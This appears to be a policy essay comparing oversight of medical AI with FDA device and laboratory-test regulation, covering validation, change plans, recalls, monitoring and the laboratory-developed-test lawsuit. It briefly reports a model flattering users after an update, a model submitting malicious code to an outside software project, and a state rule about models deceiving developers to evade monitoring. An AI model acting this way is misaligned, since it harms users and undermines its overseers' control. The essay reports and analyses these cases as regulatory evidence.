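Proficiency organisers often grade laboratories by comparing their results with those of others that use the same method. Many AI products rely on the same few models, so a shared mistake could become the normal answer for the group. The organiser would therefore have to grade against the experts' answers.

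Proficiency testing is also harder with hosted models, because a hospital has to send every case to the developer's computers, whereas CLIA forbids a laboratory to send proficiency samples to another laboratory. If hundreds of customers submitted the same 20 cases in one week, the developer could easily spot them and train the next model on them. The organiser could give each hospital a different version, with new names, dates and wording, and discard all the cases after the round. Writing fresh cases would probably be the largest cost. The programme might also have to change the tasks as people's use of AI changes, much faster than CMS added troponin.

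### Who pays, and who has the skill

Laboratories pay for validation and proficiency testing, and recover the cost through test fees. If a pathologist takes ten minutes per reading, 60 cases read twice take 20 hours. That is reasonable for a scanner that will handle thousands of slides, but a hospital with 30 different uses for AI would need 600 hours to do the same for each. Money limits validation even in ordinary laboratory medicine. According to the review of RAS testing, many centres have no resources for it.

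Protecting patients' privacy adds to the cost. Carra and colleagues note that a European hospital may have to remove identifying details from records before sending them to an outside AI company, and that people may need to check the redacted records by hand. For one set of chest X-ray reports, up to 30 people reviewed more than 850,000 pieces of text. Running a model in-house avoids this, but the researchers estimated that the hardware for a fairly large model would cost at least $60,000, not including electricity and staff.

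A large teaching hospital may be able to validate an AI system itself, but a rural clinic or a small credit union probably can't. CLIA deals with the same problem by restricting difficult tests to laboratories with qualified staff, while letting a doctor's office run simple tests with few checks. A similar rule for AI might limit a small clinic to finished products that their makers had already validated for the clinic's intended use. The clinic would then only need to confirm that the product works with its own records.

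Outside assurance laboratories could also do some of the testing. In 2023 a group of American researchers and health officials proposed a national network of them. A shared laboratory could afford statisticians and thousands of cases, and hospitals could split the cost. But it would mostly test a product on other hospitals' patients, so each hospital would still need a short local check like the ones pathologists do. The laboratory would also need income that doesn't depend on pleasing the developers whose products it tests.

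A laboratory director approves the test procedures, is legally answerable for them, and can refuse to offer a test that fails validation. Consumers who ask a chatbot about their health have nobody to check it for them. Someone at home with chest pain can't test the chatbot on 60 past cases, and wouldn't know the right answers to compare its answers with.

Home pregnancy tests, like chatbots, are used without a laboratory director, so the FDA requires the manufacturer to show that ordinary people can use the test and read the result correctly. This is feasible because the test checks for only one condition. For chatbots, proficiency testing is more realistic, since an organiser could put unseen medical questions to any public chatbot without the developer's permission. The organiser could publish the scores, but developers have no certificate that could be revoked if their chatbot did badly.

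## Changes, monitoring and recall after authorisation

A maker's clinical study and a laboratory's 60-case test both apply only to the version of the product tested. Afterwards, suppliers discontinue parts, engineers fix bugs, and users find faults that the studies missed. US device law therefore sets out which changes need a new review, requires makers to report injuries, and provides for recalls. These rules are all harder to apply to general-purpose AI models than to scanners, because the models change more often and in ways that even their developers can't fully describe.

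### When a changed device needs a new 510(k)

Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), a maker needs a new 510(k) clearance before selling a device with a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or with a major change in its intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) explains how makers should judge for themselves whether a change needs clearance. A maker that decides it doesn't must record the decision, and an FDA investigator can ask to see the record.

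The rule also covers improvements, so a maker that redesigns a part to prevent injuries will probably need clearance. If a change could significantly affect safety, the maker must seek clearance even when the device passes the usual tests. An unexpected test result can also mean that a change that looked minor needs review.

Small changes can also add up, so the maker compares each new version with the one the FDA last cleared. Suppose a maker changes a scanner's lamp five times, and each new lamp is 2% dimmer than the one before. The fifth lamp is almost 10% dimmer than the one the FDA cleared, and the maker has to assess that whole difference.

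Philips went back to the FDA several times about changes to its pathology scanner. In 2017 it applied to add a new display. Two years later it applied again, partly because the display's panel would come from a different manufacturer. According to the FDA's *Special 510(k)* summary, the new panel had the same technology and size, and Philips's risk analysis found no new risks. Philips still repeated its tests of sharpness, dead pixels, brightness, reflections and colour, with the same pass marks as before. FDA records show another application for a significant change to the image management software.

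This was tedious, but Philips knew what a display panel could affect and how to measure it, whereas a developer that retrains an AI model has no complete list of what to check.

### Plans for future changes

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a device maker get permission for certain changes in advance. Covington traces the first plans to 2020. In December 2022 Congress gave them a clear legal basis by adding section 515C, *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section applies to all kinds of device, not only those with AI.

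The FDA reviews a predetermined change control plan together with the device. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale, 2025) describes the plan's three parts. The description of modifications lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it against pass marks set in advance, and release the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

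Paulsen and colleagues, who work at the FDA, give the example of an imaging system whose software highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the maker to speed up the software as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. If retraining makes it 20% faster and it passes the tests, the maker can release the new version without a new application. The maker can't use the plan to release a version for a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan doesn't mention one.

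The FDA wants plans to contain a limited number of specific, testable changes that keep the device within its intended use. For example, a maker might retrain its software on data from more patients of the same kind, or accept images from another model of scanner. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, explains that a change needs a new submission if it is outside the plan or can't meet the plan's acceptance criteria. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too.

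To guard against drift between products, Section 515C also requires a competitor that uses the device as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the maker later changed under the plan.

In June 2025, FDA cleared PathAI's pathology image viewer, AISight Dx, along with a plan for later changes. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* sets out what PathAI must do before adding compatible products.

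| Addition | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| An FDA-cleared scanner and its original file format | A clinical study, plus tests of measurements and speed |
| Another FDA-cleared file format from that scanner | A close enough pixel-by-pixel match or, failing that, a clinical study |
| An FDA-cleared display | A test of the display with the complete system |
| A web browser | A pixel comparison and a speed test |

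The FDA took 238 days to review the viewer and its plan, according to 510k Database's *K243391 AISight Dx*. Less than ten weeks after clearance, MLO's *PathAI expands AISight Dx primary diagnosis clearance* (2025) reported that PathAI had used the plan to add two Roche scanners. The plan is workable because the FDA has already cleared the scanners and displays it covers, and because the viewer still only shows images.

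### Planning for a model that changes unpredictably

The developer of a general-purpose model would struggle to write the first part of such a plan. It could say that it is retraining the model to write better software, but retraining changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. The new version might also be better at Portuguese, worse at converting units and more likely to agree with users. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley found that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June versions, a change that a developer would be unlikely to list in a plan.

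Testing every ability after each update would take many test cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 95% to 93%, a tester needs about 2,200 cases for each version. Testing 200 abilities this way would take about 440,000 cases per version. With the usual 5% false alarm rate, about ten abilities would appear to have changed even if none had.

A plan is more realistic for a product with one job. A firm with a dosing tool could describe the change as "replace the model with a later version from the same developer", then list the dosing tests the tool must pass. The FDA might find this description too vague, but other changes in the model matter less if the tests cover the tool's intended use well. Hall Render reports that the FDA thinks plans may help manage some changes to generative AI devices but recognises that others may be difficult to specify.

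Such a plan only works if the firm controls when the model changes. The developer of a hosted model might update it overnight, which could change the tool's advice even though the tool's code stays the same. Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate notice of updates and the right to stay on a fixed version. This gives them time to test, but they probably can't keep the fixed version forever, because developers retire old models. A firm that runs downloaded weights avoids the problem, but has to install any improvements itself.

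### Reports and recalls

Device makers generally have 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that one of their devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if they happened again. The deadline is five working days if the maker has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals have reporting duties too, but reporting is voluntary for patients and doctors in private practice. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE.

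In a recall, the maker may take the device back or correct it where it is, for example with a software update. Companies start most recalls themselves, although the FDA can order one. Under the 2017 guidance, the maker may need a new 510(k) if the correction alters the device instead of restoring it to its original specifications. Retraining an AI model to stop it missing small tumours alters the model, for example, whereas replacing a scanner's cracked lens only restores the scanner.

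Lee, Dai and colleagues (*JAMA Health Forum*, August 2025) examined recalls among 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6%) had a total of 182 recalls, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and many of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation.

These figures are difficult to interpret. Publicly traded companies made just over half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Pressure from investors may have led them to launch products too early, as the researchers suggest, but these companies may also have had more customers to notice faults. A recall of an AI-enabled CT scanner, for example, may also have nothing to do with its AI.

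Babic and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) studied MAUDE reports for AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. They linked 823 devices to 943 reports, but a handful of devices accounted for nearly all the reports, so hundreds had few or none. Some of these may be very safe, but the researchers concluded that the reporting system is not good enough to assess the safety of AI devices. It was designed for individual malfunctions and doesn't readily capture problems such as accuracy that declines as a hospital's patients change.

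An earlier analysis by Lyell and colleagues (2023) found that 82% of 266 reports involved problems with the data going into the AI, such as poor images. A technician can see that a mammogram is blurred, but if the software overlooks a tumour in a sharp image, the hospital may not find out for years and may then blame the radiologist.

In 1986, congressional auditors estimated that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of device problems to the FDA. Congress has since required hospitals to report, so the share is probably higher now, but it isn't known. Rost rates the accountability of the FDA's system for AI devices as "strong", partly because of MAUDE, the agency's database of device problem reports. That rating seems too high for errors that nobody notices, since they won't be reported.

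There is also little public evidence that manufacturers monitor their own devices. In Salih and colleagues' review, only 43 of the 519 FDA summaries (8.3%) documented measures such as logs, version control or continuous evaluation.

### When a chatbot gives bad advice

Device reporting rules don't currently apply to general chatbots, and extending them would not be enough to catch most bad medical advice. Suppose a man with chest pain stays at home because a chatbot reassured him, then dies of a heart attack. The developer may have a record of the conversation but doesn't know that he died. The hospital learns of his death without seeing the conversation, and his family may not know that he asked a chatbot.

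Even if someone reports the conversation, it may be unclear who should investigate. If the man used a health app built on another company's model, the fault could be in the app's instructions or in the model.

A developer can recall a hosted AI model much faster than a surgeon can replace a faulty hip implant, as with the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026. But recalling a general-purpose model also takes it away from customers who use it for work unrelated to the fault, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

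### The FDA's options for monitoring

The FDA wants to find more faults without waiting for injury reports. A slide presentation by Paulsen quotes agency officials who increasingly think AI needs monitoring where people use it. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that the agency asked companies in September 2025 how they measure their devices' performance in use. The law firm points out that hospitals hold much of the necessary data, so makers need to deal with patient consent and privacy.

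The agency's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI goes further and considers three forms of monitoring, which Crowell & Moring list as re-benchmarking, clinician review of sampled outputs, and checks for declining performance.

Re-benchmarking means repeating the pre-sale tests, at regular intervals or after a change, and comparing the results with thresholds set in advance. As with the scanner's lamp, the maker should keep comparing the device with the version the FDA authorised, so that small losses can't add up unnoticed.

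In the second form, independent clinicians would read a sample of real conversations or other outputs. This could reveal problems that the tests' designers missed, but it is a poor way to find rare errors. Suppose a device gives 100,000 answers a month, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Clinicians who read 500 random answers would have a 61% chance of seeing none of the 100 dangerous ones. They would find more by concentrating on riskier conversations, such as those that mention chest pain.

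The third form is checking for changes in the patients, the data or the underlying model. A hospital might start treating more children, or a developer might update its model. The FDA asks how device makers should detect such updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. In 2024 Innolitics suggested running the same tests every night to catch unannounced changes.

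Nightly tests should quickly reveal a large change, such as a model that suddenly refuses to discuss overdoses. Smaller changes take longer to detect. If a device makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 answers, a nightly test of 500 prompts will find one error every two nights on average. If an update doubled that rate, the maker would typically need at least two weeks of results to be reasonably sure it had risen. Repeating the same 500 prompts would also miss errors on other questions.

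The FDA is also considering whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring, though it recognises that they too would need to be evaluated. Arnold & Porter report that when a maker finds or plans a change, the possible requirements range from keeping an internal record to getting FDA authorisation first. Lenz points out a gap in the current quality rules. They require new verification when a maker changes the design, but performance can decline without such a change, for instance because the patients are different.

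### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The discussion paper asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this. It argues that a pre-sale study tests one version on one group of patients and may bankrupt a small company before it earns anything, whereas monitoring can find failures nobody predicted. Innolitics helps companies bring AI devices to market, so it would benefit from cheaper authorisation, but its point about the limits of a single study is sound.

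The FDA is already trying a version of this trade in a pilot called TEMPO, which, according to MedTech Dive, exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent. Lenz is more sceptical about wider use because, in her experience, the device centre has been reluctant to accept data collected after sale, even though earlier FDA guidance allowed such data to fill some gaps.

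The harm a fault does before someone stops it depends on three quantities:

People affected = uses per day × share of uses that go wrong × days until someone stops it

The table applies this to two imaginary tools.

| | Discharge letters that omit an allergy | Advice that wrongly reassures people with chest pain |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that go wrong | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
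| Days until someone stops it | 7 | 365 |
| People affected | 35 | About 180 |

The chest pain tool makes a tenth as many errors but affects five times as many people, because its errors are harder to notice. A nurse can spot a missing allergy and correct the letter, usually before it does any harm, but nobody can correct the chest pain advice after a fatal heart attack. The trade therefore makes sense for the letters but not for the chest pain tool, unless the maker finds a quick way to learn what happens to patients, such as calling them the next day.

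An incident at OpenAI shows the trade working under favourable conditions. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The update had done well in the company's tests, which did not specifically measure this behaviour. Users noticed almost immediately, and OpenAI began to reverse the update on 28 April. Conditions were favourable because the fault was frequent and obvious and the company could reverse the update, although this did not undo any decisions that users had already made.

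Monitoring is little help against a single catastrophic event. If a model gave someone the missing steps for making a dangerous pathogen, the first clear sign might be an outbreak. Removing the model wouldn't stop the disease, and investigators might never learn that the person had used AI. Watching for suspicious requests is worthwhile, but developers can't do it for downloaded copies. For harms like this, most of the evidence has to be gathered before release.

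The trade also depends on companies doing the monitoring they promise. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that she expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates. Drug makers have not always kept similar promises. The FDA approves some drugs on early evidence if their makers agree to complete confirmatory trials later. In 2022 a government inspector found that 104 of 278 such approvals still had incomplete trials, and about a third of those were past their planned completion dates. Once a product is on sale, its maker has less to gain from a study that might force it off the market. The 2022 law that created change control plans for devices also let the FDA require confirmatory drug trials to be under way before approval. The FDA could similarly check that an AI device's monitoring works before the first sale and set the error rate at which sales must stop.

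### Incident reporting for frontier models

California, New York and the EU have written separate reporting rules for developers of the most powerful AI models. The table compares them with the device rules.

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device reporting | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause them if repeated | 30 days, or five working days for some urgent cases |
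| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar incidents to California's | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; the voluntary code of practice gives two to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its critical safety incidents include injuries or deaths that result from stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended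 to resemble SB 53, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Under either state law, a developer ordinarily would not have to report the death of one person who followed a chatbot's bad medical advice. The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, including any incident that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health. Bad advice could therefore qualify if the developer learned of the death and its connection to the model.

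California's SB 53 also covers near misses less well than the device rules do. A device maker must report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody was hurt. Under SB 53, a developer must report deception that injures nobody only if the model deceives the developer itself to evade controls or monitoring, the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it, and it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. SB 53 appears not to require a report of that incident, because no harm resulted and the model was deceiving outsiders rather than its developer.

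Reports under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary that doesn't identify the developers. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report could show others how to repeat an attack. But Babic and colleagues were able to find the gaps in device reporting because MAUDE is public, and researchers outside government won't be able to check California's reports that way.

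## Who may regulate laboratory-developed tests

The FDA can demand injury reports and recalls only for products under its legal authority. For years it counted laboratory-developed tests among these products but mostly did not regulate them. When it tried to regulate them, a federal judge ruled that Congress had never given it that power. These tests are an ordinary part of medicine, and the Congressional Research Service's examples include some COVID-19 tests, genomic tests for cancer and most newborn screening.

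### From 1976 to the 2024 rule

The two sides disagree about when the FDA first claimed authority. A 1973 FDA regulation defined diagnostic products to include "systems" for diagnosing disease and made no exception for laboratories. Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments three years later. In 1977 the FDA exempted laboratories from registering as device makers if they mainly provided a service using devices made by others. FDA's *Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) argued that this exemption would have been unnecessary if a laboratory could never be a device maker.

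The judge dated the claim to 1992, when the FDA said in a draft policy that it could regulate "home brew" tests as devices. After laboratories objected, the agency dropped the draft and assured them that it did not plan to use this authority routinely, according to Papagiannopoulos's chapter on the case, *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*.

The FDA had a reasonable case for leaving laboratory-developed tests alone in the 1970s, when most were simple and hospital staff ran them by hand, in small numbers, for local patients. By the 2000s, large companies were running complex genetic tests on samples from all over the country. In 2010 the FDA said it was reconsidering its policy, and in 2014 it published a draft framework for phasing in regulation over nine years. Two years later the House Appropriations Committee told the agency to stop and let Congress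 write a law. In January 2017 the FDA published a discussion paper instead of final guidance.

In 2020 Robert Charrow, general counsel of the health department, which the FDA belongs to, wrote a memo questioning whether the FDA had any authority over these tests, which he described as services, not goods. The department then reversed its position, announcing that the FDA would not require laboratories to seek premarket review unless it first went through formal rulemaking. A new health secretary, Xavier Becerra, withdrew that policy in November 2021. The FDA later dismissed the memo as one official's opinion that nobody had authorised for release.

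Congress considered two competing bills, neither of which became law. The VALID Act would have put test kits and laboratory-developed tests into a single category under the FDA, with more review for riskier tests. A laboratory could also have earned a certificate for a type of technology, then offered many tests based on it without a separate review of each. The VITAL Act would have left regulation of laboratory-developed tests to CMS, the agency that certifies laboratories. VALID came close to passing in December 2022, but congressional leaders left it out of a large spending bill.

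The FDA then acted alone, publishing a rule on 6 May 2024 that added ten words to its definition of diagnostic products: "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". Gibbs and Mullen (2024) note in "The End*, of a Long and Winding Road" that the agency had received more than 6,500 comments on its proposal and dealt with them in under five months.

The enforcement plan mattered more than the ten words it accompanied. Laboratories would have had to report injuries and keep complaint files after one year, and register, list their tests and meet labelling rules after two. Manufacturing standards would have applied after three years, premarket review of high-risk tests after three and a half, and review of the rest after four.

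The FDA also planned to exempt many tests from some or all of these requirements. Tests already on the market would not have needed premarket review unless the laboratory changed them substantially. Tests that New York State had approved under its own, unusually strict programme would not have needed it either. Manual tests of the kind used in the 1970s would have been exempt from every requirement.

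### How the judge reached his decision

The American Clinical Laboratory Association, whose members include Quest Diagnostics and Labcorp, sued, as did the Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional society. On 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan of the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas ruled for them. Papagiannopoulos sets out the judge's reasoning.

He started with the legal definition of a device, which lists items such as instruments, machines and implants and ends with "other similar or related article". Everything else on the list is a physical object, so he read "article" to mean a physical object too. He considered a laboratory test to be a service that trained professionals perform when a doctor orders it.

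The FDA had said it was regulating the "test system", meaning the reagents, instruments and other equipment that together produce a result. Jordan thought this term blurred the difference between a kit that a company packages and sells and tools that laboratory staff temporarily combine to do a job. A radiologist who reads an X-ray uses a device but does not make one, and heart surgery does not become a device because the surgeon uses a scalpel and sutures. He reasoned that if combining tools for a medical purpose counted as manufacturing, the FDA could regulate almost any procedure.

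Jordan also noted that Congress passed the main device laws in 1938 and 1976 and the main laboratory laws in 1967 and 1988, and never indicated that the two sets overlapped. A House report on the 1988 law, CLIA, described existing federal oversight of laboratories without mentioning the FDA. Jordan concluded that Congress saw unsafe devices and inaccurate laboratories as separate problems. If the FDA had already had power over laboratories' own tests, he wrote, CLIA would have been largely pointless.

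Violating the device law can be a crime. On the FDA's reading, tens of thousands of laboratory professionals had been violating it for decades, protected only by a policy that the agency could revoke at any time. He also found it implausible that Congress had intended this.

The Supreme Court's June 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* changed how the judge approached all these questions. Since 1984, under a doctrine called *Chevron*, judges had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. *Loper Bright* ended that doctrine and required judges to find the best reading of the law independently. The decision came about seven weeks after the FDA published its rule, so the agency had written the rule under *Chevron* but had to defend it under the new standard.

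Overruling *Chevron* mattered less here than it might seem, because Jordan thought the text was plain and *Chevron* never helped an agency that contradicted plain text. But *Loper Bright* still lets judges give weight to an interpretation that an agency adopted early and kept to, so the argument over 1973, 1977 and 1992 mattered legally. The FDA had a weaker claim to that weight because it had said little until 1992 and then mostly assured laboratories that it would leave them alone.

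Jordan set the rule aside for the whole country, not just for the groups that had sued. Because he found that the FDA had exceeded its authority, he didn't have to decide whether the rule was sensible.

### The FDA's best answers

The FDA had a good reply to the comparison with surgery, which was to distinguish designing a test from performing it. A laboratory chooses the reagents, writes step-by-step instructions and sets the result that counts as positive. Staff then run the test on patients. On this view, the laboratory "manufactures" the test once, when it settles the design. It may then run the same written procedure 50,000 times, as a hospital would with a purchased kit, whereas a surgeon adapts each operation to the patient.

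The agency also pointed to an odd result of the laboratories' position. Everyone accepted that it could regulate individual reagents and instruments. If the laboratories were right, the agency would lose that authority once someone combined those parts into a test that produces a diagnosis.

The laboratories argued that several parts of the device law apply only to goods in "commercial distribution", whereas they sell results and keep their equipment. The FDA called this a business model, and its lawyers argued that a laboratory that charges the public for the use of its test has put the test on the market in the everyday sense, even if no object changes hands. Otherwise, they said, a company could avoid oversight through a decision unrelated to safety.

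The FDA relied on a gap in CLIA, under which CMS checks whether a laboratory measures a protein correctly, but not its claim that the protein reveals Alzheimer's disease. The two laws could therefore work side by side, and the Supreme Court had said in 2024 that judges should presume overlapping laws can coexist.

This argument seems stronger than the judge acknowledged. CLIA also covers laboratories that run FDA-authorised kits, and someone has to check that their staff are competent and their machines are calibrated. CLIA would still have been needed even if the FDA had reviewed the design of every test.

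Congress also appears to have assumed the FDA's authority in some of its laws. One sets special Medicare payment terms for certain tests performed only by the laboratory that developed them, if the FDA has cleared or approved the tests. That condition makes little sense if the FDA has no power over such tests.

The FDA had no comparable answer on the history. Its lawyers could cite claims of authority from several decades, but the agency had hardly ever applied its reading of the law to the people it supposedly covered. A different judge could arguably have ruled the other way on the statutory text.

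### Twenty bad tests

In November 2015 the FDA published case studies of 20 laboratory-developed tests that it said had harmed or might have harmed patients. Sachs (2015) noted in *FDA Releases Report Detailing Problematic Laboratory Developed Tests* that the report came out just before a congressional hearing, and that members of Congress had asked what evidence of harm existed at the previous hearing. The agency estimated that each false negative from one test with poor sensitivity cost $775,278, according to AJMC's *FDA Regulation of LDTs*.

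A month later, the laboratories replied case by case in the Association for Molecular Pathology's *Facts FDA Ignored* (2015). The table lists five of the disputes.

| Test | The FDA's complaint | The association's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Lyme disease | Many people with positive results don't have the disease | Tests the FDA has cleared also give many false positives, because missing a case is worse |
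| OvaSure, for ovarian cancer | Nobody had shown that it detects the cancer | It did lack validity, but better CLIA oversight would have stopped it |
| Whooping cough | False positives led doctors to declare an outbreak that wasn't real | The test was sound and doctors misread the results |
| HER2 result in Oncotype DX, a breast cancer test | It can miss tumours with high HER2 | Doctors use a separate HER2 test to choose treatment |
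| Human papillomavirus test on samples in an unapproved fluid | Nobody knows how many infections it misses | Laboratories should have validated it, but errors appeared only after five weeks' storage |

Some of these replies are good. Another of the FDA's 20 examples, an ovarian cancer test called OvaCheck, never reached American patients, because other scientists reanalysed the data and found serious flaws. The association concluded that FDA oversight might have prevented harm from only a few of the 20 tests.

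Other replies are weaker. The association calculated an error rate of 0.016% from the eight false positives the FDA had described among 50,000 to 70,000 Lyme tests. But those were only the errors that came to light, since nobody had rechecked the rest of the patients. If 50,000 people without Lyme disease took a test with 99% specificity, which would be very good, about 500 of them would get a false positive.

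By saying that improved CLIA oversight might have stopped OvaSure, the association also concedes that the existing oversight did not. The FDA reported in its later discussion paper that women without symptoms had undergone major surgery after being screened for ovarian cancer with tests that turned out not to work.

Even if the FDA had been right about all 20 tests, they would not show how common bad tests are. The agency estimated in 2024 that laboratories offered 79,114 tests of their own, so 20 is about one in 4,000. The true number of bad tests could be many times higher, but the FDA had no register of the tests and had never enforced injury reporting for most of them. It lacked better evidence than anecdotes partly because of its own enforcement policy.

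### The pandemic as an experiment

COVID-19 gave both sides better evidence. The FDA did not extend its hands-off policy to laboratories' coronavirus tests. FDA Law Blog's *FDA, Testing, and COVID-19* (2020) explains that laboratories outside the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) needed the FDA's permission before testing patients. HHS OIG, the health department's watchdog, found that many public health laboratories could not use the CDC's own test for weeks, while the FDA had authorised no other. People who fear that premarket review will keep useful tests from patients can cite this as an especially clear example, though the faulty test was the government's.

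The FDA then relaxed the rule. Laboratories could start using a test once they had validated it themselves, provided that they told the agency and sent in their data within 15 business days. In *Covid-19 Molecular Diagnostic Testing* (2020), the FDA officials Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel described this as putting laboratories "on the honor system". When the agency examined 125 of the applications, it found design or validation problems in 82 (66%).

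That share is alarming, but a validation problem could be a study with too few samples, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of the tests gave wrong answers. The FDA turned down several applications and worked with the laboratory in most cases. Laboratories had also prepared the applications in a hurry, for a new virus, so the figure is a poor guide to a test that a hospital has run for ten years. It does show quite well that certified laboratories with qualified staff can believe they have validated a test when an outside reviewer would disagree.

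Reason, a libertarian magazine, made a related criticism of the FDA's other evidence. Laboratories had submitted some of the bad tests that the agency cited, and the agency had rejected them or sent them back for revision. Review had worked in those cases, but the FDA could catch only the tests submitted to it.

### Theranos

Both sides also use Theranos as evidence. The California company said it could run many tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, and it began selling tests to the public in 2013. The FDA cleared one of them, for herpes, and the company offered others as laboratory-developed tests without FDA review. In October 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Theranos used its own machines for only a small share of its tests and that employees doubted the machines' accuracy. The company later voided two years of results from those machines. In 2022 a jury convicted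 its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

Supporters of FDA authority say premarket review would have required Theranos to provide evidence before the first patient gave blood. Opponents reply that the existing system stopped the company. CMS inspectors found dangerous failings at its California laboratory, and in July 2016 the agency announced it would revoke the laboratory's certificate.

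The CMS inspectors did catch Theranos, but only after about two years of sales and a newspaper investigation. However, the company deceived investors and business partners, and it might have tried to deceive FDA reviewers too. Its fraud supports unannounced inspections more than it supports giving authority to either agency. We can learn little from it about honest laboratories that make mistakes, the main subject of the 2024 rule.

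### What the rule would have cost

The FDA was quite unsure what the rule would cost, estimating between $12.57 billion and $78.99 billion over two decades. It acknowledged that laboratories might raise prices and spend less on developing tests.

Laboratories would have had the most trouble covering the cost of tests for rare diseases. *The FDA Wants to Cut a $636,732 Toll on Cancer Tests* (Gayed, 2026) gives the FDA's current fees as $636,732 for a premarket approval application and $28,653 for a 510(k). If a laboratory ran a test for a rare inherited disease 200 times a year, then over five years the approval fee would add $637 to each test, before the cost of any studies, and the 510(k) fee would add $29. Most tests would probably have qualified for a cheaper route, but the laboratory would still have had to find enough patients with the disease for a study.

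The FDA tried to deal with this by exempting tests that met an unmet need, but only when a laboratory within a health system ran them for that system's own patients. A specialist laboratory that tests samples from hospitals across the country, which is a sensible arrangement for a rare disease, would not have qualified.

Opinion was less divided than the lawsuit suggests. Laboratory managers interviewed by Pew Charitable Trusts, a policy research organisation, worried about costs and lost access but generally agreed that well-designed FDA oversight could make patients safer. Some patient groups, including the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm, the National Brain Tumor Society and the Ovarian Cancer Research Alliance, supported the FDA in court in Public Citizen's *Memorandum of Amici Curiae*. The laboratories could answer that their tests often do as well as approved kits in proficiency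 testing, as the College of American Pathologists' comparison of cancer gene tests suggested.

### After the judgment

The government did not appeal. On 19 September 2025 the FDA formally deleted the ten words. Gonzalez (2025), in *Ten Words We Won't Miss*, notes that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., signed the new rule himself, which is unusual for an FDA rule. In the new rule, the FDA conceded that the ranges for the 2024 rule's costs and benefits overlapped, so the costs might have exceeded the benefits. It also said that its figures left out any effect on innovation. Gonzalez was pleased to see this, but an overlap between two wide ranges means only that the FDA didn't know whether the benefits would exceed the costs.

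The judgment leaves some questions open. Jordan defined the service as one that staff develop and perform within a single laboratory. Papagiannopoulos notes that Jordan did not explain what happens if more than one organisation develops the test. The judge's reasoning also seems to apply to tests that the FDA's old policy never covered and that the agency had always insisted on regulating, including those for screening donated blood and those for use in declared emergencies. In the next pandemic, a laboratory could argue that it needs no permission to start testing.

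In 2026 both agencies moved towards lighter rules. CMS asked for comments on its CLIA regulations by 14 September. Sundling (2026), a pathologist urging people to respond, reports in *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing* that a professional society expects CMS to propose deregulation next. In its own response, the Association for Molecular Pathology (2026) supported the principle that all clinical laboratories should meet or exceed CLIA standards, and stressed the need for "nimble innovation". In 2015 the same association had argued that a modernised CLIA could do what the FDA wanted to do. If CMS now loosens the rules instead, patients will have neither FDA oversight of these tests nor a modernised CLIA.

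The FDA proposed moving the tissue tests that doctors use to choose cancer drugs out of its strictest class. Gayed, who writes for investors, reports that one of the two dominant makers had asked for the change. Test kits still need FDA review but tests that laboratories build themselves don't, so cheaper authorisation would narrow the gap between kit makers and laboratories.

### The price of not enforcing a rule

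An agency that claims authority but doesn't use it may be unable to use it later. The FDA estimated that by 2024, 1,181 laboratories were offering an average of 67 of their own tests each, and together added about 10,000 new tests a year. These laboratories had hired staff, signed contracts and built businesses on the assumption that device rules did not apply to them.

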